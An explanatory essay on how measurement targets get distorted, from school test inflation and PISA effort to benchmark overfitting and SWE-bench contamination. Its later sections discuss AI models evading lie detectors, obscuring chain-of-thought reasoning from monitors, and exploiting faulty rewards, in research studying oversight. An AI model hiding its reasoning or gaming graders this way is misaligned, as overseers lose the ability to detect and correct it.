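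Test security could matter too. In 1987, John Jacob Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, wondered why pupils in his state kept scoring above the national average, and found that other states reported the same. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. *Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes such inflated scores to lax security, whatever the stakes. If schools reuse the same questions and teachers can see them in advance, scores may rise even when little depends on the results.

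This objection weakens the claim that high stakes alone cause inflation. But it gives another reason to trust NAEP, since a teacher who sees one booklet learns about only part of the test. Stakes probably matter too, because a teacher who can see the questions has more reason to use them when a bonus depends on the result.

Jacob's finding about effort is a bigger problem for the comparison. If pupils tried harder on the Iowa test to avoid repeating a year, their Iowa scores may have become a better guide to what they knew. Their state test scores would then have understated what they knew, because they did not try as hard on that test. The gap between the two tests may therefore reflect effort as well as inflation.

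Changes in who takes a test can also distort its results, because leaving out low scorers raises the average even if no pupil has improved. In 1998, many states excluded more pupils with disabilities or limited English from NAEP's reading test than before, and NCES notes that states with larger increases in exclusion tended to report larger gains.

Kentucky was one of the states whose 1998 NAEP gain came under suspicion. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher used the state's own test to check the gain, comparing the fourth-graders whom NAEP had excluded with similar pupils who had taken the state test. The gain since 1994 was as large as first reported. This suggests that Kentucky's pupils did become better readers, though later and by less than KIRIS had implied.

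The mix of pupils who take a test can change even when schools exclude no one. *Beyond Exclusion* (Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet, 2026) studied attendance on the day of a high-stakes test in Chile. The test's effect on attendance ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 4, depending on pupils' grades and age. It reduced attendance only among younger pupils with low grades. Testing a random sample of pupils avoids this problem only if the sampled pupils attend.

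### When Wales stopped publishing league tables

School league tables work like surgeon report cards. The government publishes each school's exam results and need not attach a bonus or penalty, but parents can choose another school and head teachers may feel ashamed of a low position. England and Wales both published tables for secondary schools until Wales stopped in 2001.

Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, used this difference to estimate the effect of publication. They compared pupils' progress in England and Wales before and after the policy change, using results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16. Subtracting the change in England's results from the change in Wales's removes any fixed difference between the countries and any trend that affected both equally.

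Abolishing the tables reduced Welsh results by nearly two GCSE grades per pupil relative to England, about the difference between a C and a B in two subjects. Burgess and colleagues found no effect in schools that had been in the top quarter of the tables, which makes sense if the tables worked mainly by embarrassing schools with poor results. Abolition also had no consistent effect on segregation between schools by ability or income, although critics of league tables often worry that publishing them makes it worse.

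If the extra grades reflect extra learning, they are a benefit of publication rather than a distortion of the measure. Hospital staff went back to their old habits when the auditor left, but a pupil who learns more because the school is worried about its ranking keeps the knowledge.

However, the league tables published the same GCSE results that the study uses as its measure. Burgess and colleagues therefore cannot separate learning from exam coaching the way researchers could by comparing KIRIS with NAEP. English schools might, for instance, have become better at choosing exams their pupils would do well in. The study also compares only two countries, whose education policies were diverging in other ways after Wales gained its own government.

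Publishing results may focus effort less narrowly than a formal target does. The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, a briefing on schools and hospitals, describes how English hospitals responded to waiting-time targets by concentrating on patients at risk of waiting longer than the target allowed, at the expense of those who had waited much less time. But a league table can have a similar effect if its headline figure is the share of pupils who pass a threshold, since schools then gain most from helping pupils just below it.

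### Pupils who have no reason to try

American pupils gain nothing from doing well on the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds that governments use to compare their school systems. The Hechinger Report points out that a good score won't help them get into college and that they never see their own results. In 2012, Shanghai came first in mathematics and the United States came 36th out of 65 countries and economies.

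In *Measuring Success in Education* (2017), Gneezy, List and colleagues tested whether effort accounted for part of this gap. They gave tenth-graders at two American and three Shanghai high schools a 25-minute test of 25 old PISA mathematics questions. Just before the test, some of the American pupils, chosen at random, received an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills, and would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Pupils in Shanghai received a similar offer in their own currency. None of the pupils knew about the money in advance, so it could not have led them to study more.

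| Effect of the money | United States | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers, out of 25 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.3, not statistically significant |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

Without payment, many American pupils stopped answering questions in the second half of the test, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Payment raised the share of these later questions they attempted by about 10 percentage points. Paid pupils also got more of the questions they attempted right, so they were not just guessing. Pupils in Shanghai kept answering to the end with or without payment.

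Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same increase in effort would raise the US score on the real PISA by 22 to 24 points, enough to reach 19th place in 2012 if other countries' scores stayed the same. But pupils elsewhere may also be holding back, and if everyone tried harder, the United States might rank lower than 19th. The two American schools were not a national sample, and the effect may be smaller on the real test. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) added a fourth Shanghai school in the published version and reached the same conclusion.

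Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, told The Hechinger Report that he did not accept that the lack of payment distorts international comparisons. The experiment gives reason to doubt him, but it cannot show how large the distortion is across 65 school systems.

Another possible explanation for the Shanghai result is that some pupils were also holding back, but money was the wrong way to motivate them. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) find that money's advantage over psychological incentives is greater in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic cultures. Boys in Shanghai did gain about one correct answer when paid, while girls gained almost nothing. Still, pupils who answer nearly every question without payment are probably trying fairly hard.

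Lack of effort lowered scores by different amounts in different countries and among Americans. Payment raised scores most for pupils who were expected, from their earlier results, to score near the US average. Much weaker pupils attempted more questions when paid but gained little, presumably because they could not do the mathematics. Without payment, scores do not distinguish pupils who could not answer a question from those who could but didn't try.

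NAEP has the same weakness. Gneezy and colleagues cite an experiment by Henry Braun, Irwin Kirsch and Kentaro Yamamoto (2011) in which money improved twelfth-graders' performance on NAEP's reading test. NAEP can still track learning over time if pupils try about equally hard each year. If effort falls, though, its scores will fall even when pupils know as much as before.

### The same exam at low and high stakes

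Comparing NAEP with a state test always leaves some doubt about whether stakes or content caused the gap. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023) avoids this problem by studying one exam whose stakes changed. Brazil used its ENEM exam to assess high schools, and its selective federal universities also adopted it for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017. Since most Brazilians attend college near home, the exam mattered little to final-year pupils in some states while pupils in other states were using it to compete for places at the best local universities.

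Higher stakes made students' scores better predictors of whether they stayed in college and graduated, with correlations rising by roughly 10–30%, depending on the outcome. The scores may also have become better predictors of earnings, but most of the students were too early in their careers for this to be clear.

This is compatible with Frankel and Kartik's model if gaming ability partly reflects persistence, which probably also helps students finish their degrees. Reyes and colleagues found that students from private schools improved on a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most on those that best predicted later success, which suggests that they learned more than tricks for passing the exam. Students who had not been trying may also have started to, which would make their scores more accurate.

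The higher stakes also widened the gap between private-school and public-school pupils in Brazil by about 10%. Private schools there often build their teaching around the exam, so a high-stakes score may predict who will graduate while understating what poorer students could achieve with the same preparation.

The Brazilian results are compatible with those from Kentucky. Koretz and Barron asked whether a rise in Kentucky's average scores reflected learning, while Reyes and colleagues asked whether Brazilian scores identified the students who would succeed. If every score rises by the same amount without any added learning, the average becomes misleading but the ranking of students stays the same. The Brazilian students also had a personal stake in the test, a university place, whereas Kentucky's bonuses went to teachers, who could earn them by preparing pupils for a narrow set of questions.

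### Getting pupils to try without getting schools to coach

NAEP's random sampling makes it hard for schools to choose who will be tested, if exclusions and absences stay low. Its varied questions make narrow coaching less useful. Because NAEP doesn't report results for individual schools or pupils, schools have little reason to coach, but pupils also have less reason to try. The studies in Kentucky and Texas cannot show which of these features does most to prevent score inflation, since NAEP has all of them.

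Researchers can look for signs of low effort, such as blank answers, very fast responses and scores that decline towards the end of the test. But these signs can have other causes. For example, a pupil who leaves the last questions blank may be bored, or may work slowly and have run out of time.

Gneezy and colleagues' study suggests that a reward for test scores can increase effort without encouraging coaching if pupils learn about it too late to prepare. The payment made the test a target for the pupils, yet it probably made the American scores a better measure of what they knew, because the only honest way to earn more was to work harder on the questions. If the researchers had offered the money to teachers a year earlier, the teachers could have earned it by coaching.

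A test like NAEP could pay pupils in the same way and still withhold results for their schools. Pupils would expect the payment after a year or two, but few would find it worth preparing, because their chance of being selected is small, the questions are unfamiliar and only $25 is at stake.

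## Held-out tests used only to choose between models

If developers use a test only to choose among finished image classifiers, which are programs that label photographs, the test cannot change any of them. Unlike pupils, who can try harder or get coaching from teachers when a test matters, a finished classifier gives the same answers whether or not anything depends on them. But choosing the top scorer still makes its score overstate how well it performs, and the error can grow much larger when developers use past scores to design their next models.

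### Why the winner's score is too high

Developers usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets. A model learns from the training set. Developers then use the validation set to compare models, or settings of one model, and finally use the test set to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new examples. The validation and test sets are "held out", meaning that the model does not learn from them.

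The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test data in a "vault" until the end. If developers use the data repeatedly and pick the model with the fewest errors, that model's test error rate will be lower than its true error rate.

Suppose a developer has 100 classifiers that would each label 90% of all photographs correctly. The developer tests them on the same 10,000 photographs, and they make their mistakes independently of one another. The standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in one score, is

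√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

The best of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true figure. The winner therefore scores about 90.75%, although it is no better than the others. The table shows how this excess depends on the number of models and the size of the test.

| Equally good models compared | Winner's excess with 1,000 test items | Winner's excess with 10,000 test items |
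|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.75 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.0 points |

The excess in the winning model's score grows slowly with the number of models compared and shrinks with the square root of the number of test items. Testing the winner once on new photographs removes this excess, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over.

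A developer can choose well even if the chosen model's score is inflated. If the models' true accuracies typically differ by 3 points and luck typically shifts scores by only 0.3, almost all the variation in scores comes from real differences in accuracy. A model that scores 5 points above average will then be about 4.95 points better than average. The 0.05-point gap is the regressional Goodhart effect.

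The excess shrinks further when the models are similar, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests. If the 100 classifiers tend to fail on the same photographs, so that the luck in their scores has a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected excess falls from 0.75 points to about 0.38. This is because the luck they share raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which classifier wins.

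Selection is more of a problem on a public leaderboard, because competitors may make different numbers of attempts. Suppose one company privately tests ten versions of a model on 1,000 questions and publishes only the best score, while a rival tests one version. If all eleven are equally good, the first company will appear about 1.5 points ahead. A reader who doesn't know how many versions each company tried cannot correct for this.

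### Designing the next model from the last score

So far, the developer has finished all the models before testing any of them. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that this is little cause for concern, since machine-learning tests usually have at least 10,000 items. The greater worry is adaptive overfitting, the error that results when researchers see how their earlier models scored before they design the next one.

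As an extreme example, suppose a researcher who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each sheet scores about 50%, give or take half a point, and the best will probably score about 51.6%. The researcher can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answering each question by a majority vote of all the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test, because each original score gave a little information about the right answers, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

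One defence is to reveal fewer test scores. The Ladder, a method for machine-learning competitions by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, gives a competitor a new score only if a submission beats that competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes the core idea as restricting how competitors interact with the test so that the organisers can safely evaluate many models. If the initial score were 50% and the margin two points, the researcher with the random sheets would most likely learn nothing, since even the best sheet would fall short of 52%.

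The reusable holdout, a method by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the researcher sees only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the researcher sees the held-out score with a small random amount added. For example, if a model scored 95% in training and 94.8% on the held-out data, the researcher would see 95%, but if it scored 99% and 90%, the researcher would see something near 90%. The researcher learns about the held-out data mainly when the training score is misleading, and so can reuse the same data for many more tests.

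Without such protection, researchers can retire a test they have used too often. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and demoting the old one to a validation set after each round.

### Less damage than researchers feared

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand. Recht and colleagues built new versions of both, drawing images from the same sources and following the original labelling instructions.

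Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. This looks like adaptive overfitting, but the pattern across models does not fit. If researchers had only been learning the quirks of the old tests, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the models stayed in almost the same order, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracies roughly followed

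new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

A model that scored 90% on the old test would get about 79% on the new one, and a model that scored 95% would get about 88%. A gain of 5 points on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 8.5 on the new one. For ImageNet, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues think their new images were simply harder. They had asked online workers to pick the images that belonged to each category, and compared three new ImageNet tests that differed in how often workers had picked the images.

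| Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Small choices in building a test could therefore account for the whole drop. However, the study cannot rule out that overfitting inflated every model's old score by about the same amount.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a way to check for this. It randomly divides each competition's test data into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winners, stay hidden until the end. Since both parts come from the same data, they should be equally hard, so a public score much higher than the private one is a sign of overfitting or luck.

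*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. It looked most closely at 34 that were scored by accuracy. The two scores nearly always agreed well. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each of these had a very small test, a test based on only seven people, or a split that was not really random.

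Overfitting was easier to find among the best submissions, as expected if their makers had adapted most to the public test. In a competition to predict customers' insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions did about one point worse on the private test than on the public one. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest that a test should have at least 10,000 items to guard against overfitting.

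The damage may have been so small for several reasons. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, perhaps because they mostly build on clear improvements. Researchers also choose from a limited range of models, since they train them all in similar ways on the same data and don't submit random answer sheets. Recht and colleagues could not tell which explanation mattered more.

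More recent work has not overturned these findings. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) looks back on both studies and concludes that, surprisingly, reuse of tests was not the main problem. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings of a model. In about 40% of them, the search replaced one setting with another that did better on the validation data but worse on new data. This is a reason to keep a separate test for the final choice, particularly when a program can try far more settings than a person would.

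### When test questions end up in the training data

The classifiers in these studies learned mostly from fixed collections of images, which made it fairly easy to keep the test separate. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where test questions and their answers may also appear. This overlap is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen the answers, but has memorised a fifth of all the answers. It will score 68%, and making the test ten times as long would not change that if the model had memorised the same share.

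OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes contamination in one of the most widely used programming tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 public software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden automatic checks test whether the fix works. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 after experts had screened 1,699 problems for mistakes.

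To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for at least some problems. Gemini, for example, needed only one problem's ID to produce its description and the exact code change.

OpenAI also checked 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

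| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The checks demand details that a correct fix need not have | 35.5% |
| The checks require features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

These faults make contamination more harmful. About 82 of the test's 500 problems were extremely hard or impossible to solve from the description alone. A programmer who solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can gain an advantage if it has memorized what the hidden checks require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called "edit_only" that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from a later version of the software.

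OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting them. The audit does not show how many points each model gained from this exposure, so it cannot be used to correct the scores or the ranking. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

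Companies compete on such tests, but a test can be contaminated even when no one is aiming for a higher score. A company that collects public code for ordinary training can pick up the answers by accident, so publishing a test may be enough to make its scores unreliable.

OpenAI recommends that test publishers protect their tests with passwords, and that developers filter their training data for "canary strings", unique markers that identify a file as part of a test. It also favours tests that experts write privately. For programming, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But *Separating signal from noise*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too.

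### Discarding models that fail a safety test

Held-out tests could also help developers decide whether a model is safe to use. Suppose they have a detector that can often recognise misalignment, meaning that a model does not pursue what its developers intend. They could train the model until the detector finds nothing wrong, or they could leave the detector out of training, run it once at the end, and discard any model that fails.

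The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argues that using a test to choose between models is very different from training against it, in a post that the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. In his example, developers have a list of training ideas, of which only 10% produce an aligned model. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. But a small change to a misaligned model that fails the test would be enough to make it pass.

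Suppose that out of 1,000 ideas for training a model, 100 would produce aligned models and 900 would produce misaligned ones. A held-out test passes 90 of each. If developers use the test only to choose between trained models, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalise the model during training whenever it fails, training may make just the small change needed to pass the test without making the model aligned. Nearly all 1,000 models would then pass, and a model that passes would have close to the original 10% chance of being aligned.

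| How developers use the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train against it | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Run it once, after training | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Run it and a second, independent test after training | 81 | 9 | 90% |

The second test in the last row is as accurate as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It passes 81 of the 90 remaining aligned models and 9 of the 90 remaining misaligned ones.

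Discarding models works for the same reason that picking the best of 100 classifiers does limited harm. It affects which model the developers keep, but it doesn't train any model to pass. The drawback is that developers have to throw models away. With one test, only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so developers would need to train between five and six on average to get one they could use. With two tests, they would need about 11. A company that can afford only two training runs would have a 67% chance of ending up with no model that passes even one test.

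### When the tests or the ideas share a weakness

The 90% figure depends on the two tests failing independently. Suppose both tests check for signs of dishonesty, and half the misaligned models that pass one also pass the other. Then 45 misaligned models pass both tests instead of 9, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is 81 out of 126, or 64%. If exactly the same misaligned models pass both tests, the second test adds nothing.

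MacDermott's example also assumes that developers pick their next idea without considering why the last one failed. They would probably study the failure. If they found the cause, more of their later models would be aligned. But they might remove only the symptom that the test picked up. If that raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 50%, a model that passed would have only a 17% chance of being aligned. The developers would then be training against the test by hand, much as the researcher with the random sheets used old scores to build a better answer sheet.

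The ideas may also tend to work or fail together, because the people who come up with them share many assumptions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and all the ideas work, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none of them do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the first failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. If the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will eventually get one, even if every idea is bad.

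Another objection is that good ideas may be much rarer than one in ten. If only 1% of ideas work, a model that passes the same 90%-accurate test has about an 8% chance of being aligned. If aligned models are also only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, that chance falls to about 2%. In both cases, discarding models that fail still works better than training against an easily fooled test, but not by enough to make the result safe.

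Training against a test can also work better than using it only to discard models that fail, if the training makes enough models aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would be better off than with the 50% they get from discarding, even though every model passed and the test could no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. The result depends on whether it is easier for training to make a model aligned or to make a misaligned model pass.

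Some evidence suggests that a good detector can make fixing the model easier. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which the research organisation FAR trained language models with a lie detector that reads their internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, one common training method produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, and other settings were favourable, the models lied less than 25% of the time. That is still too often for developers to do without another test, and the detector used in training may no longer be reliable.

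### Which detectors to keep out of training

AI developers can look for misalignment in what a model does, in its internal activity, or in its chain of thought (CoT), the text a language model writes while reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest view of which of these they may train on, arguing that they should train only on the model's final output and never on the methods they use to find out how it got there. Otherwise, he says, the model will learn to hide its reasoning from those methods, as a model did in an OpenAI experiment when its chain of thought was graded.

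Mowshowitz thinks even selection is risky, because any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model adds some pressure to fool the monitor, and the pressure accumulates. OpenAI was similarly concerned that if it repaired only the flaws its monitor revealed in a training exercise, the model might learn to exploit the flaws the monitor missed. It had not found evidence of this happening.

This and MacDermott mostly describe different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. Discarding a finished model and starting again from an unrelated idea puts very little pressure on the test. Repeatedly fixing whatever the monitor reports puts more pressure on it, because each report influences the next model. The Kaggle results suggest that people can do a lot of this before a large test loses much of its value. But the image classifiers and prediction models on Kaggle could not hide anything,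 so those results may be too reassuring when applied to a deception detector.

Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how models work internally, disagrees with a blanket ban on training on internal activity. His post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that all training rewards some proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to accept training on outputs but forbid training on internal activity, and he wants experiments to settle what happens. He also doubts that tools for reading internal activity are good enough yet to serve as a final test, so developers may lose less by training on them than Mowshowitz fears.

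Nanda does think some methods are more dangerous than others. A "probe" is a small program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one associated with lying. If developers train against a probe that stays the same, they can probably build a new one afterwards that still works. But if they update the probe every hundred steps or so, the model may end up with internal activity that no such probe can read.

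Bronson Schoen, another AI safety researcher, replied that it is important to keep some detector that hasn't been used in training. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its chain of thought, and after that its internal activity. If they train directly on its internal activity and the bad signs disappear, they may only have taught the model to disguise them, and they have nothing deeper to check. Nanda answered that there are different kinds of probe for internal activity, and one might fail while another still worked.

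*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a compromise: train on some detectors and reserve others for evaluation. The reserved detectors are useful only if they catch misbehaviour that the training detectors miss, so developers should choose detectors that tend to fail in different ways. But the essay also says that developers could plausibly train against all their detectors safely if these were varied enough, because behaving well might then be easier for the model than fooling them all.

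Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that there is no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, since good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. But he responded that developers must keep at least one held-out test, and never train on it or anything remotely similar. He thought the chain of thought was the best candidate.

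The essay replied that a model may not learn to reason well in high-stakes situations if its training never includes anything like them. This is a real drawback of holding a test back. But without a held-out test, developers would struggle to find out whether training on everything had worked, so the case for reserving at least one detector seems stronger. The 64% example shows that the reserved detector also has to differ from the ones they train on.

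Developers could also count how often they have used a held-out test. Beren Millidge, whom the essay quotes, compares repeated fixing and retesting to the statistical problem of running many comparisons and reporting the one that succeeds. Statisticians demand stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Millidge suggests that developers should likewise scrutinize a model more closely the more rounds of correction it has been through, and abandon the whole process if the model ever fails a held-out test.

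## Reasoning traces that training does not grade

A language model writes its reasoning and its answer as one continuous text, so a reward for the answer also changes the reasoning before it. This can reduce the model's monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict properties of the model's behaviour. It also conflicts with an assumption in Kokotajlo's proposal to keep the chain of thought as a held-out test, which is that developers can leave it out of training by not grading it.

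### One reward for the whole sample

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In the common method that Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use, each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = the attempt's reward − the group's average reward.

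Suppose two of four attempts at a sum are right and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. The right attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the right attempts more likely, in both the reasoning and the answer, whether or not it helped. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the main problem with training reasoning models: "one final reward supervises many tokens." For example, *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that sentences a model writes after finding the answer can get the same credit as the ones that led to it.

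Leaving the reasoning ungraded therefore means only that the grader does not read it. Developers have a good reason to leave it ungraded. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" made its reasoning less revealing without stopping most of its misbehaviour. OpenAI had also found that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, acknowledges that light training pressure on the reasoning can produce more capable and better-behaved models. It calls giving up that improvement a "monitorability tax".

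### How a penalty on answers reaches the reasoning

OpenAI's advice still lets developers penalise bad answers. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues show that this too can make the reasoning less revealing. They call the effect feedback spillover. Similarly, the help line's bonus for short calls could change the satisfaction scores even though the bonus did not depend on them.

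A model writes its reasoning, c, in response to a prompt, and then writes its answer, o, in response to both the prompt and c. The probability of the whole text is the probability of c times the probability of o given c. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the training update for one attempt has two parts:

update = A · ∇log P(c | prompt) + A · ∇log P(o | prompt, c)

Here A is the attempt's advantage, and each ∇log P is the change to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it writes) that would make that piece of text more likely. A penalty on the answer lowers A and can affect the reasoning in two ways.

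First, the part of the update that comes from the answer can change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. A change that stops the model from mentioning something in its answers may also stop it from mentioning that thing in its reasoning.

Training can also change reasoning it does not grade, because the answer depends on the reasoning. Suppose a model gets the right answer four times by copying it from a hint. Each answer earns 1 point for being right and loses 1 point if it mentions the hint.

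| Attempt | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | No | No | 1 | +0.5 |

Reasoning that mentions the hint has an average advantage of about −0.17, while reasoning that leaves it out has +0.5. Training will therefore make the model mention the hint less in its reasoning, even though the grader read only the answers. If mentioning the hint in the reasoning did not make the answer more likely to mention it, grading the answers would not, on average, change how often the reasoning mentions it in this way.

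Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each route. For the shared parameters, they used two separate models, one to write the reasoning and one the answer, as Kokotajlo had proposed. For the other route, they removed the penalty from the reasoning's part of the update, so only the reward for getting the task right affected the reasoning. All four attempts in the example are right, so their reasoning would have an advantage of zero and this part of the update would not change it.

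### Three tasks with a penalty on the output

Drori and colleagues trained small models on three tasks, each with a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for some feature of the output. They also checked the reasoning for that feature, but never used the results in training.

| Task | What the penalty covered | Change in the ungraded reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer to a script that contains the correct one | Using the word "verifier", or talking about reading the script | The monitor found fewer mentions of reading the script | No spillover, and rewards stayed high |
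| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it came back, with the same reward |
| Answer a question using a hint that gives the answer | Mentioning the hint | The model mentioned the hint much less | The model mentioned the hint about as often as without a penalty, but earned almost no reward |

In the script task, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time. It could do so reliably only by reading the script, so its reasoning had become less informative while its behaviour stayed the same. The polynomial result is less clear because Drori and colleagues had shown the model a method that does not require expanding the derivative, and the model may have switched to it in some cases.

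The paper's abstract calls the remedies a "Pareto improvement" over ordinary training, meaning that they improve monitorability or performance without worsening the other. That description fits the first two tasks but not the third, where even one remedy alone lowered the reward.

The same team's earlier research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In one long run on a similar script task, another language model judged whether the model talked about reading the script. The judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no mention) to 1 (a mention), while the model passed the task 87% of the time. A commenter asked how hard the team had tried to get such results, since needing many attempts would be fairly good news for monitoring. The team replied that the penalties on particular words had worked the first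 time, but the judge had needed a few different prompts.

### Spillover on unfamiliar tasks

Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found that checking the reasoning on the tasks where developers penalise outputs may not be enough to contain spillover. They gave two small models multiple-choice questions with leaked information, such as the user's opinion or the scores a grader would give. They told the models to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured using it. In some runs, the models also lost reward if their summary for the user revealed that they had used the leak.

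The models trained on three kinds of leak and were tested on a fourth. They also answered medical questions from users with dangerous false beliefs. Even when the penalty covered only the summaries, models used the leaked information on the new tasks without showing it in their reasoning. On one question about a burn, a model chose the user's preferred essential oils instead of the correct treatment.

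This shows that spillover can extend to new tasks, but not how often it does. The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, and the models could use the leaks without any written reasoning.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Reasoning can become uninformative even when training does not penalize the model for what it mentions. Yan and Hewitt trained models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, they told the model to keep its response within a word limit but rewarded it for going over. In another, they told it to score two equally good responses but rewarded it for preferring the one by Google's Gemini. In the last, they told it to write working programs but rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others.

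By the end of training, these models did what the faulty reward favoured 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases. Some models reasoned mostly about staying within the length limit but wrote responses three times as long as it allowed.

Training changed the answers, but the reasoning was still mostly about the instructions in the prompt. Spillover from a penalty cannot explain this result. A proxy can therefore become less informative because what it stands for changes while the proxy stays the same.

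Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, saw a similar problem in two of three environments. In one, a faulty grader for mathematics problems accepted either the right answer or any negative number. A model trained only on that grader's rewards wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct steps, but then gave an answer that exploited the fault.

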